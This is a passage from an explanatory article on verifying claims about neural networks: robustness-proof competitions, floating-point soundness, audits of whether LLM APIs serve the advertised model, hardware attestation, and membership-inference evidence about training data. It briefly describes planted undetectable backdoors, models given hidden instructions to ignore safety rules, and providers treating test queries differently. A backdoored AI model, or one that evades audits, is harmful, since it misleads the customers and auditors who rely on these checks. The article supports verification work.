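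Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. Agate, an unfinished program, gave 955 of the 1,135 incorrect answers. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

False proofs are harder to count than false counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. They do know the answers for some sets, such as Manino's puzzles, where SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect answers.

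A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, while no other verifier proved more than 123. The proposers had already removed most images with counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets. Its 200 proofs may all be right, but the competition provides little evidence either way. In the long term, the organisers want each verifier to produce a proof that someone else can check.

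The organisers also changed the rule for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one verifier could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to a slightly looser version. Under the new rule, the input must meet the conditions exactly, and so must the output when the organisers run the network on that input with fixed versions of the software. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise another verifier that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that a borderline counterexample could still pass on one computer and fail on another.

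### The gap to language models

The 138-million-parameter network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their leading models. The size gap is even wider for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The transformers in the ViT set had to be shrunk to two or three layers, and the winner still solved only 62 percent of the instances.

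Another kind of proof needs less computation and works for larger networks. It uses a number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If the margin at x* is greater than L × ε, no input within ε can have a different label. For the two-neuron network, L is 2, so the margin of 0.35 is enough for ε = 0.1. For large networks, a program can only calculate an upper limit on L, and if that limit is too high, the check will reject inputs where the network is robust. The check itself takes milliseconds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that researchers have now applied it to models with a billion parameters.

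### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Most of these proofs assume that a network calculates with real numbers. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of binary digits. Because the computer rounds the result of each operation, the order of operations can change the answer. The usual 64-bit format can represent 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, but not 2⁵³ + 1. A computer that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right rounds the first sum to 2⁵³ and gets 0. If it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, it gets the correct answer, 1.

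Each neuron in a network adds up a list of numbers, and graphics processors divide the additions among many small units to save time. The order of the additions can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and it can change from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output the network would have with real numbers. A practically sound verifier bounds every output the deployed network could produce. They proved that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, and the same small sum shows why. A careful verifier rounds the bottom of each range down and the top up. If it works from left to right, it gets a range of 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2 for the first sum and 0 to 2 for the answer, which covers both possible results. If it subtracts first,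 it never needs to round, and its range contains only 1, which is correct for real numbers but leaves out the 0 that a deployed network might produce.

Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can't avoid the problem by always adding the largest numbers first, because this order also sometimes misses the lowest possible result. They suspect that finding an order that works is itself NP-hard, which would mean that achieving practical soundness takes much more computation.

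They also tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They ran β-CROWN, one of the methods inside the competition's winner, in three configurations, so they tested ten configurations in total. The test networks classified handwritten digits correctly in some computing environments and incorrectly in others. One of them labelled 98 percent of digits correctly at one numerical precision and 0.1 percent at another. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of them.

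All eight verifiers passed the easiest test involving the order of additions. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono also passed a harder one. None passed the hardest one or the test involving precision, so none is practically sound. The network in the hardest test did not misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, but each of the other networks misbehaved in at least one.

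These networks were made to mislead verifiers, and rounding seems to matter much less in ordinary ones. Murray tested three normally trained image classifiers with a certifier that does the Lipschitz check in exact arithmetic. The search found false certificates only when ε was around a millionth or smaller, and it found none at the values researchers normally use for these models, between 0.14 and 0.3. Murray then altered the models' parameters to magnify the rounding errors. The altered digit classifier was still 98 percent accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test images. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found a nearby image that the network labelled differently. For an altered CIFAR-10 classifier, Murray refuted 370 certificates, about 8 percent of those issued.

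So a user who trusts whoever trained the model has little reason to worry about rounding at these distances. A dishonest trainer poses problems beyond rounding. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a trainer can give some kinds of model hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection will find.

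### Ways to account for rounding

One solution is to include rounding in the proof. Murray calculates the most that rounding could change the margin for any input within ε, and requires the original margin to be large enough to cover this as well. For networks that use 32-bit numbers, this stricter check reduced the share of test images that were both correctly labeled and certified from 95.4 to 95.3 percent on handwritten digits, and from 36 to 28 percent on CIFAR-10. With 64-bit numbers, the share did not fall. The check certifies no inputs for the deliberately altered models, which is the safe result. It also certifies none at 16-bit precision, which is common in large models.

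Murray checked the underlying theory with proof software, but the certifier is a separate Python program with no such proof. The theory also assumes that the computer rounds every operation separately in the standard way. Many AI chips combine several operations and round only once, and the theory doesn't yet cover them. Other verifiers that account for rounding have had more trouble with larger problems. One, for example, worked on images of 7 by 7 pixels.

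Another solution is to use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Adding them causes no rounding, and the order makes no difference as long as the total stays within range. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues regard this as a possible route to practical soundness. The provider would have to convert the network and deploy the converted version.

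A provider could instead fix the hardware, the software and the order of every operation. Szász and colleagues proved that range bounds are practically sound if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding as the deployed network. Fixing the environment would suit a network inside a car or an aircraft better than a cloud service, where the provider may move work between different chips. A cloud customer would also need evidence that the provider keeps the environment fixed. Numerical variation between environments also makes it harder to tell which model a service is running.

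### What a robustness proof leaves out

Even a practically sound proof shows only that nearby inputs get the same label, which may be the wrong one. For example, a network that labels every picture as a cat is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and a verifier can prove robust. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained to make such proofs easier. One labelled 84 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66 percent when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. Another, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, had an accuracy of 57 percent and a certified accuracy of 35 percent. A user who wants protection against larger changes may have to accept more mistakes on ordinary images.

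Although each result rests on a proof, certified accuracy is measured on a sample and, like the translator's 97 percent, may not hold for a user's own inputs. A user who has the parameters can instead run the verifier on each new image. Suppose an attacker has altered the image by less than ε. If the verifier proves that the network is robust at the altered image, the network must give the original the same label, so the attack has failed. This is an advantage over testing, but a customer with black-box access can't use it.

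The changes that a proof covers may also be much smaller than the ones a user expects. One of the competition's test sets, which concerns a robot's camera moving indoors, covers movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations as small as 0.00025 degrees. A proof at that scale would not cover the larger movement caused by someone bumping into the robot.

Proofs address users' concerns more directly when a network has only a few inputs and each has a clear meaning. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and advise a pilot which way to turn. Engineers wrote ten properties for them, covering whole ranges of flight conditions instead of only conditions close to those of one recorded flight. The best verifiers settled all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Another test set requires proofs about controllers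 that cover every state within set limits, and the winner settled all 12 instances. These systems have two to six input variables.

Deciding what the proof should cover is difficult with text. In the safeNLP set, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network sorts the lists into two classes, for example to recognise when someone is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked for a proof that the small network gives every point in the box the same label. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But nobody has proved that the language model will place a new rewording inside the box, and a counterexample may not match any real sentence.

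The law firm's translator has the same problem. Before anyone could prove it robust, someone would have to define which contracts count as close to each other, and counting the changed words would be a poor way to do that. Removing the "not" from "shall not be liable" changes one word and should change the translation, while rewriting the clause in plainer English changes nearly every word but should leave the translation's meaning the same.

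## The claim that a paid service runs the advertised model

A robustness proof covers one particular network, so it doesn't help customers whose requests go to a different one. Most businesses use large language models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a provider's computers and get answers back. The provider names the model and sets its price, but the customer sees only the answers and sometimes a few probabilities.

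### Why a different model might answer

Providers can cut the cost of running a large model through quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 35 at 4 bits, so it fits on fewer chips. Quantization changes the parameters slightly, which can make the model's answers worse. A provider could also run a smaller or unrelated model and still charge the advertised price. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) add in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a provider might give the model hidden instructions or train it further, which can make it less safe.

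Substitution can also be accidental. Zhu and colleagues cite a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer. Its server ignored the name of the requested model when only one model was running, so a request for one model could get an answer from another.

Large providers also balance their load by spreading requests over many servers so that none is overwhelmed. Two identical requests can go to different servers, which may have different chips and settings. At busy times, a provider could send some requests to a compressed copy of the model. Whether this breaks a promise depends on what the provider advertised, and price lists usually name the model without specifying its numerical precision.

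### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the worse answers to three separate infrastructure faults.

One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine load-balancing change at the end of August made this worse, and in the worst hour the fault affected 16 percent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was also likely to get the same server for the next one. Another fault, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, put odd characters and broken code into some answers. The last fault,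 in a compiler that translates programs into instructions for a chip, led the system to choose worse responses more often than it should have.

InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That may well be true, but customers couldn't check it. They could see that the answers had got worse, but a broken compiler and a deliberate model swap can look the same from outside. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that even Anthropic, which had complete access, admitted it had failed to notice the problems for too long.

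The routing fault also affected some users far more than others. It affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004 percent of requests on Google's Vertex AI. A customer who ran a careful test through Vertex AI would almost certainly have found nothing wrong, while a Claude Code user with sticky routing got repeated bad answers. If Anthropic's account is right, these users were getting the advertised model the whole time. A model with the right parameters can still give bad answers when the software around it is faulty.

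### Comparing two output distributions

A language model usually chooses each next word at random, according to probabilities that it calculates, so the same question can get different answers from the same model. One strange answer therefore shows very little. To test the claim, a user has to compare the whole spread of answers from the service with the spread from a trusted copy of the advertised model, called the reference. If π(y | x) is the probability of giving answer y to prompt x, the claim is that

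π_service(y | x) = π_reference(y | x) for every x and y.

A statistical test can refute this claim but can't verify it. Refuting it is harder if the provider sends only a share q of the requests to a substitute. The service's distribution is then a mixture:

π_service = (1 − q) · π_reference + q · π_substitute.

If the provider uses a model other than the advertised one for a tenth of its answers (q = 0.1), the difference that the test has to detect is only a tenth as large as if it used that model for every answer.

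Many users find this claim hard to check because they have no reference to compare the service with. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has released its parameters, users can download it and run a copy with the same settings. If a reseller offers a closed model, users can compare its answers with those from the developer's own service, although that service may supply only text. A customer who buys a closed model directly from its developer has nothing to compare it with. Saving some answers and repeating the questions a month later might reveal that the service has changed, but it wouldn't show that the original answers came from the advertised model.

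### Tests that need only text

Asking a model its name is the easiest test, but it is unreliable. The model can be wrong, and the provider can instruct it to give a particular name. A compressed copy will also normally give the same name as the original. Zhu and colleagues note that this method fails to catch changes of size, version or precision.

A customer can also give the service a standard exam and compare its score with the published one. *Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit of resellers described below, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9 percent, a gap of about three questions. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, they scored 14.4 and 3.3 percent. A customer who used only the science questions could easily miss that Qwen2.5-7B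 had been substituted for GPT-4o-mini.

Researchers have also trained classifiers to recognise which model wrote a text. These can work well when the models differ in style. But in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers trained to tell models from their quantized copies were right only about 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

A more sensitive method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares groups of answers instead of judging each one separately. Irena Gao and colleagues applied it to language model services. The tester sends each prompt to the service and the reference several times and measures how similar the answers are, character by character. The result is

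(average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the reference's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

Suppose the average similarity within each group of answers is 0.8. If the average similarity between the groups is also 0.8, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 0, as it should be for identical models. If the similarity between the groups is 0.7, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2. To find out whether chance could produce a result this large, the tester divides all the answers at random into two new groups and repeats the calculation, typically hundreds of times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random divisions give a result at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

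### Token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which are words or parts of words. This grey-box access looks like a big advantage because it shows how close the other candidates came, which a written answer doesn't. A compressed copy of the model should produce slightly different probabilities. If the reference gives a word a probability of 0.620 and the service gives it 0.613, something about the computation is different.

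The first version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, from April 2025, held that token probabilities offered stronger guarantees than text, and that their main drawback was that many services don't provide them. The version that Cai and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year concludes instead that the method fails because results naturally vary between runs in working services.

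The variation comes largely from the order-dependent rounding described in the previous section, which can lead an honest service to give a probability of 0.613 where the reference gives 0.620. A tester who demands an exact match will therefore accuse honest providers. Allowing for rounding avoids this, but the tester may then also accept a lightly compressed model, whose probabilities differ from the reference by similar amounts.

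### The rank-based uniformity test

For open-weight models, Zhu and colleagues developed a test that gets more information from a service's text answers by scoring them with the reference model's probabilities. The service doesn't have to supply its own probabilities.

Each answer gets a score, which is higher the more unusual the answer would be coming from the reference model. At each step, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the token the answer uses has a rank of 1 if it was the top choice. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks, so an answer with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0)/4, or about 0.27.

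The tester then gets one answer from the service and 100 from the reference for the same prompt. If the service's answer scores higher than 62 of the reference's, its rank position is 0.62. When the two models are identical, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service runs a different model, the positions may cluster.

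A standard formula measures how far n positions, sorted from lowest to highest as r₁ to rₙ, are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

For four prompts, the ideal positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give an ω² of about 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61. A real test uses more prompts, and Zhu and colleagues used 100.

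Zhu and colleagues, who presented the method at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested it on open-weight models from Meta (Llama), Mistral and Google (Gemma). They varied the share of requests that went to the substitute from none to all, and averaged each test's detection rate across these shares.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 4-bit copy | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit copy | 59% | 50% |
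| Gemma 9B, 4-bit copy | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3B, 8-bit copy | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit copy | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 9B, 8-bit copy | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral or Gemma with hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 86–90% | 75–82% |

Both tests allow a false alarm rate of 5 percent, so a result of 5 percent means that the test detected nothing. The tests could barely detect the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. A user whose answers hardly change may not mind, but is still not getting what the provider advertised. The type of prompt also matters, since the rank-based test's result for the 4-bit Gemma fell from 39 to 14 percent when the researchers used programming tasks instead of ordinary conversations.

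A provider can treat test queries differently from ordinary ones, and some tests need unusual or repeated prompts. The rank-based test sends each prompt once and works with ordinary questions, which should make its queries harder to recognize. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried it against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

The test also requires far more data from the reference, a local copy of the model. Each trial used 100 answers from the service, 10,000 from the local copy, and the local copy's probabilities. The law firm could run the test if its translation service advertised an open-weight model and the firm had a suitable computer and someone who could set up an identical copy. It could not run the test if the service advertised a closed model.

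### False accusations

A service can fail these tests even when it runs the advertised model. When Zhu and colleagues applied the MMD test to a Mistral model on a service run by Hugging Face, it reported a difference in every trial. This happened because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character one place to the left, and the test compared the texts character by character. After the researchers put the space back, the test reported a difference in only 21 percent of trials. The rank-based test had reported a difference in 19 percent.

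In trials that ran the same models on two types of chip, an ideal test would have raised false alarms 5 percent of the time. The MMD test raised them in 14 percent of trials for Llama and Mistral and in 8 percent for Gemma. The rank-based test did better, at 6 to 9 percent. Rounding differences between the chips may account for some of these alarms.

For Llama models on two commercial services, Nebius and Novita, both tests reported differences in at least 94 percent of trials. That is strong evidence that the answers differed from the reference's, but the cause could be quantization, different settings, a software fault or another model. These results don't prove fraud, but they give a customer good reason to ask the provider for an explanation.

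Even a test with a low error rate can produce many false alarms if most providers are honest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 services cheat, and a test catches 95 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 3 percent of honest services. It will flag 19 cheats and about 29 honest services, so most of the services it flags will be honest. A customer who tests one honest service every day, using a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate, can expect about 18 false alarms a year.

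### The audit of shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) investigates unofficial resellers of AI models, which have a strong motive to cheat. Developers such as OpenAI and Google don't sell access in some countries, and many researchers find the official prices too high. The resellers' services, which the paper calls shadow APIs, advertise the same models, often without restrictions on location. Customers pay the reseller instead of the developer, and the reseller doesn't disclose where its answers come from.

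To find shadow APIs, the researchers searched the published code of papers from two major conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a language model API, 21 called at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for other code that used the same services. In total, they found 17 services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

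Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three of the services in depth. Each offered eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, making 24 combinations of service and model. The researchers compared the results with those from the official services.

The largest performance gap was 47.21 percentage points. On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. On a test of legal reasoning, its scores were 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers. Other models' scores dropped much less. One reseller's average loss on the science and mathematics tests was 2.6 points.

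The researchers also used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap, which sends a set of chosen questions, turns the answers into a list of numbers, and finds the known model whose list is closest. For 11 of the 24 combinations, the closest model was not the advertised one. For example, GPT-4o-mini from one reseller looked most like Qwen2.5-7B, and two resellers' versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like its ordinary chat model. In another three cases, the closest model was the advertised one, but the match was much looser than for the official service.

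To see how reliable their tests were, Zhang and colleagues set up six services of their own, three running the advertised model and three running substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised model 3 percent of the time and missed the substitutes 5 percent of the time. The MMD test's error rates were 5 and 19 percent, respectively. But the researchers chose substitutes that resembled the ones they thought they had already found, so the real error rates could be higher.

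In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a better model than the advertised one. GPT-4o-mini looked like the larger GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5, and in two cases Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reseller has little reason to make such a swap, although one of the two services that seemed to do so with Gemini charged about seven times the official price. Some of these failures may be due to careless routing or mistakes by the fingerprinting program.

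The GPT-5 results are even harder to explain. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most closely matched GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on the AIME competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about the same size as GLM-4-9B, solved 3 percent of those problems. A model this small seems unlikely to keep up with GPT-5 on competition mathematics, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can match the advertised model on standard tests. The resellers may have sent different requests to different models, or the fingerprints may be wrong. The matches were not close, with distances of 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 for the official GPT-5.

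LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet this was the model with the 47-point drop. Zhang and colleagues think the resellers may have switched off or reduced the model's "thinking", the extra text it generates before an answer, to save money. If so, customers received a much weaker form of the advertised model, and a test of identity alone would not have detected this.

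Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint as evidence of a substitution and do not claim to know what the resellers intended. Their detailed results cover three services, chosen partly for popularity, and do not establish anything definite about the other 14. The services could also have changed since. The researchers did not rerun the experiments in any of the 187 papers, so those papers' results may be right. But their authors attributed the results to a named model and may be unable to show that this model produced them.

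The researchers are less careful about price. They found no relationship between a reseller's prices and the loss of accuracy, and they say this directly refutes the idea that expensive resellers are more faithful, but 24 data points from three companies are weak evidence either way. They do have a good reason to distrust other signs of quality, because several resellers outside the audit now use badges to claim that their models have passed verification, and customers have no obvious way to check the badges.

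### Hardware attestation

A provider can also build the check into the service. Attestation is a signed statement from secure hardware about which software is running on it. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, the system that handles requests from Apple devices when a task needs a larger model than the device can run. Apple announced the system in June 2024, and its main purpose is to protect the privacy of requests. It works roughly as follows:

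1. Apple publishes the software for its servers and enters a measurement of each release in a public log. The measurement is a short code calculated from the software, and changing even one binary digit produces a different code. Apple can add entries to the log but can't secretly alter old ones.
2. When a server starts, a protected processor called the Secure Enclave checks the software and measures it.
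3. The Secure Enclave signs a statement that contains the measurement and ties it to an encryption key belonging to that server.
4. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the public log. If either check fails, the device doesn't send the request.
5. If both succeed, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.

The log makes it hard for Apple to show researchers one program and run another. Devices would refuse to use a secret version because it would have no entry in the log. If Apple logged a bad version, researchers could find it. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *11th June 2024*, called this approach the most impressive part of the design.

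According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's own staff must also have no way around the privacy protections, even during a serious breakdown, and an attacker must not be able to single out a particular user's data. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that Apple released the source code for some components, along with tools that let researchers check the log and run the server software on a Mac. Ordinary users won't run these checks themselves, but they can benefit if independent researchers do.

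The same method could show which model a service runs, provided that the measurement covers the parameters as well as the program. It would detect 8-bit copies, whose answers are almost impossible to tell from the original's, because their files are different and so produce different measurements. Rounding would cause no false accusations, because the method doesn't compare answers. Cai and colleagues tested secure hardware of this kind and found that it slowed the models down only modestly. They recommend it over software-only tests.

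Attestation moves the user's trust to the company that made the hardware. Someone who extracts a chip's secret signing key can sign false statements, and the owner of a data centre has many chances to tamper with the chips. In Apple's own data centres, Apple supplies the server software, the Secure Enclave and the device that checks them. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that, when Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, it made attestation depend on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps a permanent, cryptographically protected ledger of all the Google hardware in the system.

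A customer also needs to know which measurement belongs to the advertised model. Anyone can calculate it for an open-weight model from the published files, but for a closed model only the developer can, unless it gives an auditor access. Customers of a closed model can check that the service is still running the same file as last month, but they have to trust the developer about which model the file contains.

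A valid attestation also does not mean that the software works properly. If a provider publishes a program with a serious bug and installs exactly that program, every check will succeed. A mistake like the compiler fault that affected Claude could pass this way.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier for private training can also cover inference, the use of a finished model to produce an answer. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that it calculated the answer from the customer's prompt using those parameters. The customer's computer can check the proof quickly, and a provider that used a different model has practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

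The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes on a graphics processor. Without a proof, the same calculation takes about a second or less. Kimi K2, the Chinese model from the previous section, has about 77 times as many parameters. These proofs also work with whole numbers, so the provider normally has to convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic first. The customer then gets a proof about the converted model, whose answers may differ slightly from the original's.

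A provider could reduce the work by proving only some of its answers. It would have to commit to all the answers before the customer chose which ones to check. If the provider had used a substitute model for 10 percent of them, 30 random checks would have about a 4 percent chance (0.9³⁰) of missing every substitution. At 15 minutes each, the 30 proofs would take seven and a half hours, which might be acceptable for a monthly audit but not for checking each contract before the law firm sends it to a client.

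As with attestation, the proof shows only that an answer came from the model the provider committed to. If the model is closed, the provider could commit to a cheap model on the first day, give it the name of an expensive one, and produce a valid proof for every answer. A valid proof also doesn't show that the advertised model translates contracts well, so the firm would still have to pay translators to mark a sample.

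## Promises about training data and its deletion

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can tie an answer to a particular model, but they don't show what data the model was trained on. The law firm's translation provider promised not to train on customers' text. Suppose a former employee claims that it did, and the provider replies that it has since deleted any contracts included by accident. The firm would want to know whether its contracts were ever in the training data and, if so, whether the model still retains anything from them.

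### Why a membership test is weak proof

The audits of private training relied on membership tests, which guess from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. The auditors trained the models themselves, so they could count how often the test flagged a model trained without the record. Someone who accuses a company in court has only one finished model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the tests are unsuitable as evidence because the accuser can't show that their false positive rate is low. Measuring that rate would mean training many models on the company's data without the disputed text, but the accuser doesn't know what else is in the data and couldn't afford the training anyway.

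To estimate a membership test's false positive rate, a newspaper could run the test on articles it published after the company collected its training data. If the test flags 1 percent of them, the rate for older articles could still be higher, because newer articles mention new people and events, so a model will predict them less well even if it never trained on the older ones. On several published benchmarks, simple classifiers that never used the model distinguished old texts from new ones better than the best membership tests did. Using articles from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this problem, but only for articles from those few weeks, and companies don't always give accurate dates.

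Another way to test whether a model trained on a published text is to compare the text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication also changes what other people write online. In their example, J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally have picked "Leo Osborne". A model trained without the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the name appears in reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book does not show that the chatbot was trained on it. Some authors have cited this ability in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

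*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference tests often flag records very similar to a training record as well as the record itself, and that an accused company could use this to discredit the test before a judge. Because contracts share many standard clauses, a test may flag one of the law firm's contracts only because the model was trained on another firm's contract based on the same template.

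### How well the best tests work

Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random training text a higher score than a random unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to find out how well one of the strongest known tests could do. They tested each model by comparing it with 128 others trained on different samples of the same data. Under typical training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion. Repetition made detection easier. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

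In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters whose training data are public. The best tests averaged an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers deliberately chose comparison texts that differed from the training texts, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42. An accuser who picks the wrong comparison texts could therefore get a very misleading result.

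Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They compared a model trained on particular documents with one trained without them, a comparison that outsiders lack. The Allen Institute for AI had finished training the one-billion-parameter version of its OLMo 2 model with a stage of 50 billion tokens. Banaei and colleagues repeated this stage with the same data in the same order, but put new documents in about 0.2 percent of the positions. They chose these documents by matching 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then tossing a coin to pick one from each pair. The institute's own model served as the version trained without them.

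Training a model once on a document it hadn't seen before made the document's tokens about 2 percent more probable on average. The effect was consistent enough to rank the right document higher in 85 percent of pairs, but documents varied so much that it rarely identified one on its own. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen documents, the main test detected 3.8 percent of the inserted ones, and a refined version detected 8.8 percent. If one document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99 percent of the documents flagged by the main test would have been false positives.

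Some documents were easier to detect. With a separate threshold for posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the test caught 52 percent of those inserted. For research papers that went in eight times it caught 79 percent, although this figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Testing a whole collection was easier still, provided that the tester had a good model for comparison:

| Model used for comparison | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to test a collection |
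|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 at best | not reported |
| The public version from before the final stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| A model trained on the original data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The same training run without the documents | 0.77 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80 percent chance of detection, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The AUC of 0.57 without a comparison model is lower than the 0.68 that Shi and colleagues reported. Their texts matched in quality, date and vocabulary but not in difficulty, so differences in difficulty may explain some of their tests' success.

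Even a law firm with thousands of contracts may find it hard to assemble thirteen pairs, because each pair needs a similar contract that the provider never received. The firm also has no comparison model. Matching is essential because the model in the experiment also became better at predicting research papers that the researchers had left out, having trained on so many others. This improvement was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper, so a tester without matched papers would have mistaken it for proof that a paper was in the training data.

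### Evidence that holds up

The firm could do better by putting a random six-digit code in a contract before sending it and keeping a note of the code. The chance that a later model would rank the real code among the 100 most probable of the million possible codes by coincidence is 100 in a million, or 0.01 percent. In general, if the owner picks one marker at random from N and treats a top-k ranking as evidence of training, the false positive rate is at most k/N. The test doesn't require knowing the training data or training another model. Zhang and colleagues prove this bound holds if the owner chooses the marker at random and the marker doesn't influence other texts that the model might train on. A meaningless code in a confidential contract should meet both conditions.

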